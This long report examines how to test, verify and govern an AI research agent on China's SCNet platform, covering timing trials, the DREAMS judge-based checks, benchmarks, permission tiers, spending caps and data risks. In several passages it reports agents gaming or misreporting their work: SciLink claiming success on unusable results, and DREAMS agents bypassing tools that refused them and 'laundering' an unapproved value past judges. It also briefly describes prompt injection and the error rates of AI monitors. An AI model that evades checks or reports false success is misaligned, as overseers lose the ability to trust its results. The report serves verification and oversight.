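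The agent's time is easier to measure. *Morpheus.AI* (2026) timed agents that build and run models of living tissue. The researchers gave each run up to four hours and allowed no human help. They repeated runs that failed because of an outage, but counted time-outs, invalid files and failed simulations against the agent. The median run took 70 minutes with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 44 minutes with the smaller GPT-6 Luna. An agent can evidently do a substantial modelling job in about an hour. Calculating a speed-up would also require timing people on the same job.

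### Trials with and without AI

Controlled trials of AI assistance have mostly measured programming. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (Alimena, 2026) summarises several. In three randomised experiments with 4,867 professional developers, those with an AI assistant completed about 26 per cent more tasks. But in another trial, early-2025 tools made experienced developers about 19 per cent slower on software they already knew well. Today's agents are much more capable, so the second result is weak evidence of how they affect speed. It is still a good reason to include experienced users in any test.

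In a third trial, 69 students, researchers and professional developers worked both with and without AI. With AI, the median share of a task they completed more than doubled, but their median score on questions about the resulting code fell from 100 to 87.5 per cent. A researcher who understands a simulation less well may need longer to check it, and the comparison should include that time.

Nobody seems to have run a trial of this kind on the whole process that SCNet describes. *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers finished a task 55.8 per cent faster with AI, but notes that the experiment didn't measure AI-run research. *CFDLLMBench* (2025), a set of fluid-simulation tests for language models, states that a proper human comparison would require recruiting experts, designing a controlled procedure and measuring both effort and accuracy. It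 infers human performance from general expectations instead. The transition-state study comes closest, although it measured effort and core-hours rather than elapsed time.

Such trials are also becoming harder to run. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, found that its follow-up study of developers no longer gave a reliable estimate. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who signed up, and it couldn't accurately time people who used several agents at once.

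Timing a fixed task can miss one benefit of AI. Alimena notes that it may lead researchers to try ideas they would otherwise have dropped as too much work. For example, a chemist who would never have learned to run DFT may spend an hour with the agent on a calculation they would otherwise not have done.

### A test that would settle the claim

Scientists from outside SCNet could choose 40 tasks at random from the agent's list of scenarios. Each task would need an answer that specialists had already verified and that the agent could not access. The scientists should also record how long each calculation takes on a fixed number of cores, so that they can report results for short and long calculations separately.

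For each task, the testers would recruit two users with similar experience and toss a coin to decide which one uses the agent. Half the pairs should be new to the simulation package and half should know it well. The other user could work as usual, with any scripts or general AI tools they already have. This would reduce the refusals that METR ran into, and it would measure what SCNet's agent adds to current practice. Since the original claim may refer to work done entirely by hand, a third user could do each task without AI, if paid enough to accept that. Everyone would do one task at a time.

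The clock would start when the user first reads the task and stop when a specialist who doesn't know how the user produced the result accepts it. All users would have the same number of cores and the same place in the queue, and the organisers would record human work, queueing and computing separately. They could set a limit of three working days and, as in the tissue-modelling study, repeat a run only after an outage.

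The main measure would be the total time spent on all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of verified results:

time per verified result = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) / v

Here n is the number of attempts and v is the number that pass. Suppose the agent makes ten one-hour attempts and seven pass. Its time per verified result is 1.43 hours. If people working by hand spend eight hours on each of the same ten tasks and nine pass, their time per verified result is 8.9 hours. The agent is eight times as fast per attempt but 6.2 times as fast per verified result.

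Forty pairs should distinguish an eight-fold gain from a five-fold one about 80 per cent of the time, if the speed-up on individual tasks typically varies by no more than a factor of 2.7 either way. At eight hours a task, doing all 40 by hand would take one person 320 hours, or eight working weeks.

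## Checking that the results and the report are right

A fair timing trial should count only verified results, so it needs someone who can verify them. A careful user would make the checks in roughly this order, because tracing a number is pointless if the job that produced it crashed.

| Check | Error it catches | How the error looks |
|---|---|---|
| Did the job finish? | A crash, a time-out or a wrong setup | A log that breaks off, or a "success" message on the wrong structure |
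| Did the numbers converge? | Settings that are too coarse, or a run that stopped too early | A drag force that changes when the cells get finer |
| Does the method reproduce a known case? | An unsuitable method or a faulty installation | Plausible results, but a wrong figure for a car with wind-tunnel data |
| Does a repeat run agree? | Choices that the agent makes differently each time | Two answers to one request |
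| Does every statement match a logged result? | Invented, miscopied or outdated numbers | A figure that appears in no output file |
| Does the conclusion follow? | A claim that goes beyond the calculation | A polished report with a wrong answer |

*DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automates much of this for DFT calculations. The researchers, at the University of Michigan and the Max Planck Institute for Sustainable Materials, added most of the checks in a 2026 revision. During development, their agents had ignored convergence results, made arithmetic mistakes and tried to bypass tools that refused a request.

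DREAMS divides the work among several agents. A planning supervisor splits the research question into steps and assigns them one at a time. The DFT agent builds structures, chooses settings and analyses results, while the HPC agent requests processors, submits jobs and collects the files. If a calculation fails, a convergence agent reads its log and suggests new settings. The agents share a store called the canvas, so none of them has to remember hundreds of earlier steps. They run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and separate judges running on Claude Opus 4.8 review the settings and the reports.

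### Jobs that finish with the wrong setup

The Renmin University review shows that an agent's own "success" message is weak evidence. Wu and colleagues gave two deliberately difficult tasks to SciLink, an agent framework for materials research. It reported success on both, but both results were unusable.

In one task, SciLink had to prepare a model of a thin slab of gallium arsenide with one gallium atom missing. The reviewers expected 47 atoms in a cell about 20 ångströms tall. SciLink produced 215 atoms in a cell 61 ångströms tall, and left out the settings for electric charge and unpaired electrons that such a defect needs. Because DFT's computing time grows with the cube of the number of atoms, the calculation would have taken nearly 100 times as long as the right one. A user who counted the atoms would have noticed the mistake before running the calculation.

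The other task was to place a benzene molecule flat on a small gold cell. SciLink's built-in checker found four errors and the agent corrected its script, but the final structure was still wrong. Wu and colleagues counted eight carbon–carbon bonds where benzene has six, and concluded that the ring was badly distorted. The ring was probably intact but almost bonded to its copies in neighbouring cells, because the request, which a chemist would have questioned, specified a cell too small for it. The gold cell repeats every 4.08 ångströms in one direction and the ring's carbon atoms span 2.41, which leaves a gap of 1.67 to the next copy. Six normal bonds of 1.393 ångströms and two of 1.673 would average 1.463, close to the 1.461 in the review.

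These are only two trials, from around the end of 2025, so they can't give a failure rate for current agents, but they illustrate two of the review's general criticisms. Wu and colleagues write that nothing forces these systems to obey physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and that agents are much worse than experts at weighing the computing resources a calculation needs against its scientific value. They include PhysAgent in the second criticism, although Gao Zefeng, who co-wrote the review, leads the team that built it.

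### Convergence

For each new material, DREAMS tests the energy cutoff and then the density of k-points, the sample points that a DFT program uses to average over the electron waves in a crystal. It runs a series of calculations with increasingly fine settings and picks the cheapest setting x that satisfies

|E(x) − E(finest)| / N ≤ 0.001 eV

where E is the total energy and N the number of atoms. The language model proposes the range to test, but ordinary code makes the choice. If even the second-finest setting is outside the limit, the code declines to recommend anything.

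The test can miss errors because it treats the result at the finest setting as correct. In a car simulation, three meshes that are all too coarse to capture the air separating from the rear window could give similar but wrong values for drag. It also helps to test the quantity the user cares about, since total energy may converge before or after an energy difference does. For properties such as slab thickness, DREAMS compares the derived quantity instead.

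Comparisons between materials also need a check that every calculation used the same cutoff, k-point spacing and functional, as DREAMS requires. Changing the cutoff for one metal in a catalyst ranking, for example, would make its energy incomparable with the others. When some runs failed to converge, the DREAMS agents changed only the settings that affect how the program reaches the answer, such as how strongly it mixes old and new electron densities in each cycle.

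### Known cases

Wang and colleagues first tested DREAMS on Sol27LC, a set of 27 crystals of pure elements. The task was to find the lattice constant, the length of the edge of the crystal's repeating cube. DREAMS calculates the energy at several sizes, fits a curve and finds the minimum. These are its average errors compared with a human expert's calculations:

| Crystal structure | Number of crystals | Average error |
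|---|---|---|
| Body-centred cubic, such as lithium | 11 | 0.36% |
| Face-centred cubic, such as rhodium | 12 | 0.51% |
| Diamond, such as silicon | 4 | 1.00% |

The average error over all 27 is 0.52 per cent. For silicon, whose lattice constant is 5.43 ångströms, an error of 1 per cent is about 0.05 ångströms. The test is fairly easy, though. For lithium, two rival agent systems and a version of DREAMS without its checks all had the same 0.55 per cent error as the full system.

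The hardest case was carbon monoxide on platinum. The molecule can sit on top of a platinum atom or in a hollow between three of them, and the agents had to calculate the energy difference:

ΔE = E(top) − E(hollow)

A positive value means the molecule prefers the hollow. With the PBE functional, DREAMS got 0.1078 eV, compared with 0.108 for the human expert and 0.10 to 0.24 in earlier studies. With LDA, an older functional, it got 0.318 eV, compared with 0.320 for the expert. The next table compares the four systems on the PBE calculation, which has 26 essential steps. Each system was run at least three times.

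| System | Steps that succeeded | Error against the expert | Spread between runs | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDCrow | 23% | No result | No result | No figure |
| ChemGraph | 46% | 389% | 0.390 eV | 3.0 million |
| DREAMS without its checks | 81% | 0.2% | 0.001 eV | 1.8 million |
| DREAMS with its checks | 100% | 0.1% | 0.001 eV | 23.9 million |

When run without its checks, DREAMS reached almost exactly the right number even though about a fifth of the steps were invalid. Its tests of the slab's thickness and of the empty space above it had not converged, so the agent chose settings that seemed reasonable and carried on. The resulting errors partly cancelled. For example, if a slab that is too thin shifts both E(top) and E(hollow) by 0.3 eV, the difference between them doesn't change. On another metal the two shifts might differ, and a user who had relied on the platinum result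 would have no warning.

### Repeat runs

ChemGraph's spread of 0.390 eV is more than three times the energy difference it was meant to measure. A user who ran it once would get a number that looked definite, and would discover the problem only by running it again.

But agreement between runs is weaker evidence than disagreement. Without its checks, DREAMS produced results that agreed to within 0.001 eV even though it had made invalid choices. Its language model ran at temperature zero, a setting that makes the model pick the most likely next word, so it would tend to repeat its choices. Suppose an agent sets up one job in five wrongly. Two runs will both be wrong 4 per cent of the time if the mistakes are random, but 20 per cent of the time if they have a common cause, such as a bad instruction in a skill.

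A better repeat changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. The user could reword the request, switch to another language model, or simulate the whole car instead of half. It also helps to use a separate checker that hasn't read the main agent's reasoning, since it is less likely to inherit the main agent's mistakes. Zhejiang University's research agent, Qiushi Engine, has some of this separation. Its developers report in *End-to-end autonomous scientific discovery on a real optical platform* (2026) that its supporting agents, whose jobs include verification, work in a separate context from the agents doing the main research.

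### Tracing statements to logged results

A user can check a report by hand by looking for the output file each number came from. DREAMS does this with an append-only register. Every tool result gets a permanent identifier, which an agent must cite to use a number from that result. Code checks that the number matches the identifier, and then the judges decide whether the setting makes sense for that calculation. At the end, another judge traces each claim in the report back through every calculation behind it.

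The platinum study shows why this is necessary. The first test of the energy cutoff, from 40 to 80 rydbergs (a rydberg is 13.6 eV), didn't converge, so the code didn't recommend a value. The agent tried to use 80 anyway. It passed the number through the calculator tool unchanged, which would have registered it as a computed result. After a judge rejected that, the agent tried multiplying 80 by 1.0, which the judge also rejected, calling it "value laundering". The agents kept using 80 as a provisional value until the report judge objected. A wider test then gave 95 rydbergs, and the agents repeated the calculations that depended on the old value.

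The checks can also be stricter than the physics requires. The report judge rejected the first final report because nobody had tested the 12 ångströms of empty space above the slab. The extra test showed that every value from 10 to 18 ångströms gave nearly the same result, so the original choice had been fine, but DREAMS still had to repeat the final calculations.

Wang and colleagues tested the judges on 145 sample tool calls, some sound and some with one planted fault. The judge they use in practice got seven wrong, accepting five faulty calls and objecting to two sound ones. Error rates could be higher outside this test, because the team had refined the judges' rules using realistic scenarios of the same kind. The full set of checks takes about 13 times as many tokens, though users can switch off individual layers.

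Judges that read only the finished text have less evidence to assess. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, concludes that an automated reviewer can't be trusted on its own. Reviewers who also examined the underlying files found three types of failure.

Human authors need this check too. The DREAMS paper defines ΔE as top minus hollow and gives positive values in its main results. A later figure caption gives −0.12 eV for the same quantity but still describes the hollow as preferred. The minus sign is probably a mistake, and a reader who took it literally would conclude that the top is preferred.

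### From the number to the conclusion

The platinum study passed every check in DREAMS, but its prediction is wrong for real platinum. In experiments, carbon monoxide sits on top of the platinum atoms, while standard DFT predicts that it sits in the hollows between them. Chemists have called this mismatch the CO/Pt(111) puzzle for more than two decades.

DREAMS also estimated how much the choice of functional matters, using a method that samples many variants of one functional. The average preference for the hollow was 0.12 eV with a standard deviation of 0.01, so zero was about twelve standard deviations away. But the variants share the same basic approximation, so the narrow spread is little evidence against an error that all of them have. An agent could easily overlook this and state confidently that the molecule sits in the hollow. Wang and colleagues concluded more cautiously that this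 level of theory can't settle the question. They suggest using better functionals and correcting for temperature and for how crowded the surface is.

CalcGo's ranking of cobalt above iron needs the same caution, since the gap may be smaller than the method's error. In *Autonomous scientific discovery* (2026), a review of research agents, Guo, Di and colleagues expect people to remain central to critical judgement and accountability. Mo Fanyang of Peking University similarly argues in Xinhua's *As AI moves deeper into scientific research, experts weigh its promise, limits* (2026) that scientists still have to set up human review and verification.

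DREAMS has other limits, which its developers state openly:

- The judges check sources, operations and settings, and can't establish that a result is physically correct.
- Experts have to list the sensitive settings in advance, because the system can't identify them itself.
- The judges' rules are specific to DFT, and the team tested them only with Anthropic's models.
- The tools handle ideal crystals and flat surfaces, but not steps, defects or rearranged surfaces in any systematic way.
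- The team tested the system on one type of cluster with ordinary processors, and never on GPUs.
- All the test problems had known answers, which the language model may have seen in training.

SCNet's users would run into several of these limits. Much of the platform's computing power comes from accelerator cards, and many catalysts work because of their defects.

### The verification bottleneck

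The "verification bottleneck" argument is that AI can produce scientific results faster than people can check them. According to Zhao, Lü Zhuoheng of Shuguang Zhisuan argued at a conference in August 2026 that human checking capacity grows linearly while AI output grows exponentially.

If output starts at G₀ results a year and doubles annually, and checking capacity starts at V₀ and grows by k a year, the share that people can check after t years is

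share = (V₀ + kt) / (G₀ × 2ᵗ)

Suppose a laboratory produces and checks 100 results a year. If its output doubles each year while its checking capacity grows by 20 results a year, after five years it would produce 3,200 results a year and be able to check 200 of them, or about 6 per cent. Zhao's article includes no data for either growth rate, so the formula only illustrates the argument.

Ma (2026), in *Toward an Engineering of Science*, gives a reason for concern that doesn't depend on exact growth rates. Writing a plausible paper used to take expertise and months of labour, which filtered out a good deal of bad work. AI has weakened that filter without making verification easier to a similar degree. Readers can no longer assume that someone competent spent time on a report just because it looks competent.

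AI can also do the checking, but *The Verification Bottleneck*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reports that AI systems found only 21 per cent of the errors in manuscripts. If 20 of 100 reports had one error each, such a checker would miss about 16 of those errors. Newer models probably do better, and DREAMS suggests that AI judges do much better when they can see every step. Its platinum study produced hundreds of logged tool calls, too many for a person to review, and the judges went through them all. The checks multiplied input tokens by about 13 on both the easy and the hard problem, so token use seems to grow in proportion to the work.

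The bottleneck is therefore less serious for questions that can be answered from a log, such as whether a calculation converged or a number has a source, than for those that need a laboratory experiment. More checking inside DREAMS would not have led it to place the carbon monoxide on top of the platinum atom. The organisers of NeurIPS's *AI for Science* workshop on verification note that the true answer is often expensive, delayed or unavailable. For such cases, *The Verification Bottleneck* proposes using prediction markets, statistical thresholds and searches for anomalies to help decide which claims people should check first.

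### SCNet's answer

SCNet's safeguard is the check built into its five-step process for making agents. Lü also said the network's computing power could be used for verification. That power would allow finer meshes and repeat runs, but the user would still need something to compare the results with.

A test at this stage can catch a missing software package, a tool that returns the wrong format, or an agent that can't complete a sample calculation. If the test includes a known answer, it can also catch an unsuitable method. How much a pass means depends on the number of cases. If an agent passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate p that is still consistent with the result, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, comes from

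(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

An agent that passes one test could still have a true failure rate as high as 95 per cent. If it passes 30 tests without a failure, the highest likely rate falls to about 10 per cent, and after 300 it falls to about 1 per cent. Lü didn't give the number of tests. Running 100 tests on each of the platform's roughly 500 agents would take 50,000 jobs, a tiny load for a network that has completed hundreds of millions. Preparing 100 trustworthy answers to check each agent against would be much more work.

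Even a thorough test covers only requests like the ones in it. A car agent that passed on 300 closed cars could still fail on a convertible. The agent may also change after the test if SCNet replaces the language model or a contributor edits a skill. And approving an agent can't show that a particular user's mesh was fine enough or that the report quoted the right run. Those things have to be checked during and after each job, as they are in DREAMS. SCNet may check them too, but Lü described only the check on the agent.

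### Scores on independent tests

*ResearchClawBench* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tests whether agents can do a whole research project. It has 40 tasks in ten fields, each based on a published paper that the agent doesn't see. The agent gets a question, related literature and raw data, and has to design the analysis, run it and write a report. Experts have broken the hidden paper's findings into weighted items, and a language model, GPT-5.1, scores the report against them. In effect the total is

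score = Σ wᵢsᵢ

where wᵢ is an item's weight and sᵢ its score out of 100. A score of 50 means that the agent's evidence is as good as the paper's. Anything higher suggests that the agent may have gone further, although its developers don't treat that as proof of a discovery.

In the paper's results, Anthropic's Claude Code had the highest average among the agents, 21.5. It scored 25.5 in materials science and only 9.3 in chemistry. These averages include partial credit, so they don't mean that a fifth of the reports were right. In one physics task, for example, the best agent correctly found that a quantum computer's accuracy falls as its circuits get deeper, but it left out most of the tests that supported the original finding and scored 27.

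Agents often failed because they chose a different method or comparison from the paper's, reported figures that didn't match the key evidence, or missed the central mechanism. They rarely failed because a program wouldn't run. Their reports still looked good, and Claude Code scored 76.4 for professionalism. But ratings for qualities such as professionalism and depth correlated only weakly with the scientific score, so a user can't judge an agent's result by how well its report is written.

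Bela put Qiushi Engine first on 21 July 2026, ahead of Open Science Desktop and Claude Code, in *Chinese AI agent Qiushi Engine outperforms Anthropic's Claude Code in autonomous research*, a report for the South China Morning Post. Qiushi Engine ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and was the only agent to score above 30, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Chinese AI*, a summary from a Mexican university. Its score was still well short of 50, and Bela wrote that the system couldn't yet make new discoveries reliably. These standings are more than four months old, and stronger models have come out since.

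In a newer paper, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (September 2026), Qiushi Engine's developers report that the system led and carried out a study of how to train language models on less data, from forming the questions to combining the results. It used what it learned from its early models to design later ones. This is better evidence of original research than a benchmark based on old papers, but it is one project, described by the team that built the system.

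Wu and colleagues found little creativity in the materials agents they reviewed, which had mostly reproduced known results. Their strongest counterexample is PhysAgent, which derived Kepler's laws from simulated planetary orbits. It was supposed to do this without prior knowledge, but Kepler's laws appear many times in any large language model's training data. In a similar exercise on Newton's second law, one of PhysAgent's agents instructed another to avoid the concept of acceleration, which suggests that it drew on prior knowledge of the law.

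Agents do much better when the task is narrower. CORE-Bench asks them to reproduce a paper's results from its own code and data, and Princeton HAL's *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard now lists it as solved. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the tasks involved improving a working program. Results are lower on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose 70 tasks come from researchers' own work and include simulations. Terminal-Bench reports that the best result in the first release was 30 per cent, by Claude Opus 5.

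The SCNet agent doesn't appear in the published results of ResearchClawBench or Terminal-Bench-Science, and it seems to have no score on any other public benchmark. ResearchClawBench would test only part of what the agent does, since it concentrates on analysing existing data. Testing could start with the 27 crystals in Sol27LC, which need little computing time. A calculation of carbon monoxide on platinum would show whether the agent reports that experiments disagree with the calculated result.

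## Deciding what the agent may do without approval

The idea that SCNet's agent works unsupervised is based on a few phrases in news reports. The Star's story includes the phrase "no need for constant human oversight", but its caption omits "constant" and describes the whole network as "designed to run without human oversight". Xinhua's launch report only described the work as automatic.

An engineer can approve the plan for a drag calculation at nine and read the result at noon, while the agent does everything in between without a prompt. The engineer is still in charge, but doesn't oversee the agent constantly. The launch reports don't support the caption's much stronger suggestion that nobody supervises the system at all.

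SCNet's user agreement also ties each account to one person or organisation, who is legally responsible for any third party's claim over actions taken under it. The agreement doesn't mention agents, but "any action" presumably includes theirs. At Purdue University's computing centre, RCAC, *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* explicitly makes users accountable for an agent's commands exactly as if they had typed them. Liability determines who pays afterwards, but it doesn't ensure that anyone looks at the plan before the agent spends money or moves files.

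### Three kinds of decision

In May 2026 China's internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry jointly issued guidelines on agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) lists scientific research among the areas the guidelines cover. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* (2026), developers should distinguish between decisions only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the decisions the agent makes alone and to overrule them.

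The guidelines don't assign particular decisions to these groups. For the car simulation, a sensible division might be:

| The agent decides | The agent needs authorisation | Only the user decides |
|---|---|---|
| Read the attached car model | Read other project folders | Send the model to an outside company |
| Run a six-minute trial | Submit the five-hour job | Raise the spending limit |
| Use an approved meshing tool | Install a new package | Delete the original files |
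| Draft the report | Share the draft with colleagues | Publish the report |

The guidelines also call for stricter treatment of agents in sensitive sectors, including registration, testing and recalls, while providers of everyday office and entertainment agents would mostly assess themselves. The guidelines don't place research in either tier, so it's unclear how much they require of SCNet. The requirements may be stricter when a user is simulating a nuclear reactor than when simulating a family car.

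TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, then issued more detailed guidance on 1 July. It had held a public consultation in the first half of April, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* (2026). The guideline covers assessing, deploying, running and retiring agents in line with China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. The guideline is advisory, but SCNet has to obey those laws.

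### Reading and moving a user's data

A car designer's project folder may hold files for next year's cars as well as the one the agent was asked to work on. An agent looking for a missing setting could open those files and pass their contents to its language model. If another company runs the language model, the data has left the computing centre. *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide for researchers published by Aalto University in Finland, warns that even error messages go to the provider's servers, and that providers may keep queries for 30 days to five years. It also warns about prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text in the material it reads for instructions from its user.

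An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent can open. The Chinese University of Hong Kong says it confines its cluster's assistant, for most operations, to the folder where the user started it. At Harvard, the Kempner Institute's *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster* bars cloud agents from data classed as Level 2 or higher unless the researcher's school has a contract with the provider. Aalto advises researchers never to let an agent process confidential data, and to give it synthetic data instead. Synthetic data works for testing code, but a designer needs the real car's data to calculate its drag.

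SCNet hasn't published where its agent's language model runs. Shuguang Zhisuan, the platform's operator, promises in its privacy policy, *隐私政策声明* (2026), not to look at users' inputs and outputs except in four cases: a legal requirement, a public emergency, a separate written agreement, or a fault the user has asked it to fix. It added this section of the policy in July 2025, five months before the agent launched. The promise doesn't cover third-party services, which users must vet for themselves. A chemist who uses another company's agent on the platform may therefore have much less protection than one who uses SCNet's own.

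Sending data between centres adds another risk, because a file allowed at one site may not be allowed at the next. The Argonne and Chicago agent moved protein sequences between two American supercomputing centres to run different parts of an analysis. Pan and colleagues supplied the user's credentials only when the software ran, so the software packages didn't contain them. The credentials show that the user is allowed to transfer files, but not that the user wanted a particular file sent to a particular centre. An operator could therefore attach a list of permitted destinations to each dataset and ask the user before sending it anywhere else.

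### Spending the computing budget

An agent can waste money by repeating a failing job or, as ASCEND's design allows, by submitting the same job twice after a lost connection. Someone who gets hold of a user's account could also run their own work at the user's expense. Under the user agreement, SCNet accepts no responsibility for losses that occur before it acts on a report of unauthorised use.

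A spending cap works only if it counts jobs that haven't finished. Otherwise an agent could fill the queue before the first charge appears. Before accepting a new job, the operator can check that

S + Σ nᵢhᵢp ≤ B

where S is the amount already spent, B the cap and p the price per core-hour. The sum covers the new job and every job still queued or running, each with nᵢ cores and hᵢ requested hours.

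If the agent requested 128 cores for six hours to run the car simulation, the operator would set aside $20.16 per job, at the cloud price of $1.68 an hour for 64 cores. Under a $100 cap, the agent could submit four such jobs, but the operator would refuse a fifth because it would bring the total to $100.80. If each of the four finished in five hours, they would cost $67.20 in total, leaving room for one more. If the cap counted only finished jobs, the agent could queue 50 before any finished, at a cost of up to $1,008.

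Asking the user to confirm large jobs complements the cap. The six-minute trial run costs about 34 cents, too little to justify interrupting the user, but a five-hour run at about $17 might be worth asking about. For a catalyst study with 71 structures, one approval for the whole batch is better than 71 separate requests, which a chemist would soon start approving without reading.

Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider fears of runaway agents overstated, because people can impose computing quotas, credit ceilings, access limits and shutdowns. The argument is persuasive for spending, since a cap enforced by the billing system holds regardless of why the agent tries to exceed it. It is weaker for data, because a single small transfer can do all the harm. The limits also work only if someone sets them, and SCNet's user agreement doesn't mention spending caps, though its account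 settings may offer them.

### Submitting jobs while nobody is watching

American universities disagree about whether agents should submit jobs at all. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI*, one of the strictest policies, lets an agent run commands only after the user has reviewed and approved them. It prohibits agents from submitting jobs or running repeated cycles of work on their own, and from starting other agents. Staff can stop an agent that seems likely to harm the system or other users. The university reasons that agents behave unpredictably and that, after something goes wrong, it can be hard to reconstruct what they did.

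The University of Southern California is more permissive. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls agents that write and submit Slurm scripts an essential part of research, and says they are available on both of the university's clusters behind a "safety layer". Centres also disagree about which machines agents may run on. The Kempner Institute bans them from login nodes, the computers where all users sign in and prepare their work. Purdue RCAC's *Using AI Agents on Negishi* lets researchers run them there, as long as the heavy computing happens elsewhere.

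SCNet's agent, as its launch reports describe it, would break Arizona's rules unless the user approved each submission. ASCEND would also break them when it repaired and restarted a failed job. Under these rules, users lose overnight restarts, one of an agent's clearest advantages. Letting the agent restart an approved job up to twice, with the same data and within the original budget, would keep much of that advantage. Any other change would need the user's approval.

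### Installing and running code

Permission to run code is the broadest, because a program can read files, send data and use up computing time. It can also harm people outside the project. Thousands of people share file systems on USC's clusters, and members of a research group often share storage, so one mistaken deletion could destroy a colleague's results. Purdue points out that an agent can issue commands faster than a person can read them.

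Centres disagree about how far written instructions help. NCAR, the US centre for atmospheric research, recommends putting a short rules file in each project folder and calls this the most reliable way to make an assistant follow good practice. In the University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows*, safeguards that exist only in prompts or instructions don't count as human oversight. Both positions are reasonable, because a rule against deleting shared files will prevent many accidents, but an agent can misread or ignore it. If the agent's account has no permission to delete those files, it can't delete them even then.

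Outsiders supply much of the code on SCNet. A contributor could upload a faulty or malicious skill, and the agent might choose it because its description fits the request. The user agreement bans viruses, cryptocurrency mining and unapproved third-party software. But the operator accepts no duty to monitor everything users upload, and reserves only the right to make spot checks and remove software that may be illegal. Those terms seem inconsistent with the image of a platform that verifies everything as it is built. A safer arrangement would let the agent use reviewed tools freely, run anything else in an isolated environment, and ask before installing new software. The operator would also need to review a tool again whenever its contributor changed it.

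Chinese bodies have started to address this problem. AIIA (2026), a guide from China's AI industry alliance, covers agents like OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework that can run commands and open files with system-level permissions. It calls for trustworthy operations, controllable permissions and traceable risks. Banks, manufacturers and government bodies that are testing such agents generally keep them on private networks with as few permissions as possible. An open platform such as SCNet can't run on a private network, so it relies more on limits for each account and tool. In late July, TC260 released draft security practices for companies that provide agents and the tools those agents call, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026).

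Western governments also published advice in the same period. NSA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April. NCSC-NZ's *Joint Guidance* lists cybersecurity agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain as authors. It covers risks from an agent's own behaviour as well as outside attacks. SCNet does not have to follow it.

### Publishing the report

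The launch reports describe the agent writing a report but not publishing it. The system should block the agent from publishing without approval, because an operator can cancel a job but can't recall a confidential car design once others have copied it. Publishing also presents a scientific claim to readers who had no chance to check the calculation as it was done.

SCNet's user agreement requires labels on AI-generated content. The platform adds a visible mark and hidden data identifying the provider and the item, keeps logs, and forbids users from removing the marks. Readers can then tell that AI wrote a report, but not whether anyone checked it. An operator could also require reports to include the approver's name and a link to the logged calculations.

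Another clause in the agreement prohibits "negative publicity" about SCNet and its services. Read broadly, it could apply to a scientist who publishes the agent's error rate. The penalties for breaking the agreement include frozen accounts and deleted data. SCNet may never have used the clause this way, but it is unsuitable for a scientific service.

### Government data, hackers and weapons

The South China Morning Post warned that giving AI control of national supercomputing networks could leak government data about citizens, help hackers collect sensitive information, or give AI access to details of weapons systems. The story doesn't attribute these warnings to an expert or connect them to an incident involving the agent.

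Adults and organisations can register for SCNet, although those under trade restrictions or sanctions may be refused. Its users include government agencies, but no source shows that they have given the agent access to records about citizens. CSET's *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models*, a translation of official Chinese guidance for government offices, encourages them to use AI for paperwork and surveillance. It also urges lower-level offices to share the systems of the offices above them, but doesn't recommend a provider. Biotechnology, one of the agent's fields, seems a more likely source of personal data, since some of that work uses patients' records or genomes.

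The platform holds personal data about its users. Depending on the service, its privacy policy allows it to collect identity documents, facial features, home addresses and bank details. It also stores customers' designs and research data, which makes the hacking warning the most realistic of the three. An agent could make a stolen account more useful to a thief, who could ask it in plain language to find and summarise the valuable files. Limiting the agent to specific folders and requiring users to log in again before large transfers would reduce that risk.

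As for weapons, SCNet's user agreement forbids storing or sending information that involves state secrets or national security, so SCNet doesn't offer its public platform for classified work. No public source shows the agent accessing a classified system. A user could still upload sensitive material by mistake. For example, an engineer might upload an airflow study without realizing that a foreign intelligence service wouldn't consider it harmless.

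Some Chinese supercomputing centres appear to handle defence work. Yee reported for CNN in 2026 (*A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers*) that someone was offering to sell more than 10 petabytes of data allegedly stolen from the national centre in Tianjin. The centre has more than 6,000 clients, including defence agencies, and samples of the data appeared to include documents marked "secret". CNN couldn't verify where the data came from, but several experts who looked at the samples thought they were genuine. PC Gamer reported that other researchers were sceptical (*Hackers claim they've breached a Chinese supercomputer*).

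Yee's report doesn't mention SCNet or its agent, and the dates make a connection unlikely. The seller posted a sample on 6 February 2026, and the alleged hacker said copying the data had taken about six months. If that is true, the theft began by early August 2025, more than four months before SCNet launched the agent.

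## Comparison with the US Genesis Mission and other Chinese research agents

The South China Morning Post's story also presents the SCNet agent as part of China's competition with the United States. The headline in The Star's reprint says China launched the system "to take on" the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for using AI to speed up research. The story also calls the Genesis Mission "Washington's answer" to a Chinese policy from August 2025. It therefore describes each country as responding to the other, without attributing either claim to an official.

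### Who was answering whom

The Chinese policy is the "AI+" initiative, a plan to spread AI through the economy, government and research. The State Council finished its *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) on 21 August 2025 and released it on 26 August, according to the translator's notes. Trump signed the Genesis Mission order on 24 November, and SCNet launched its agent on 23 December.

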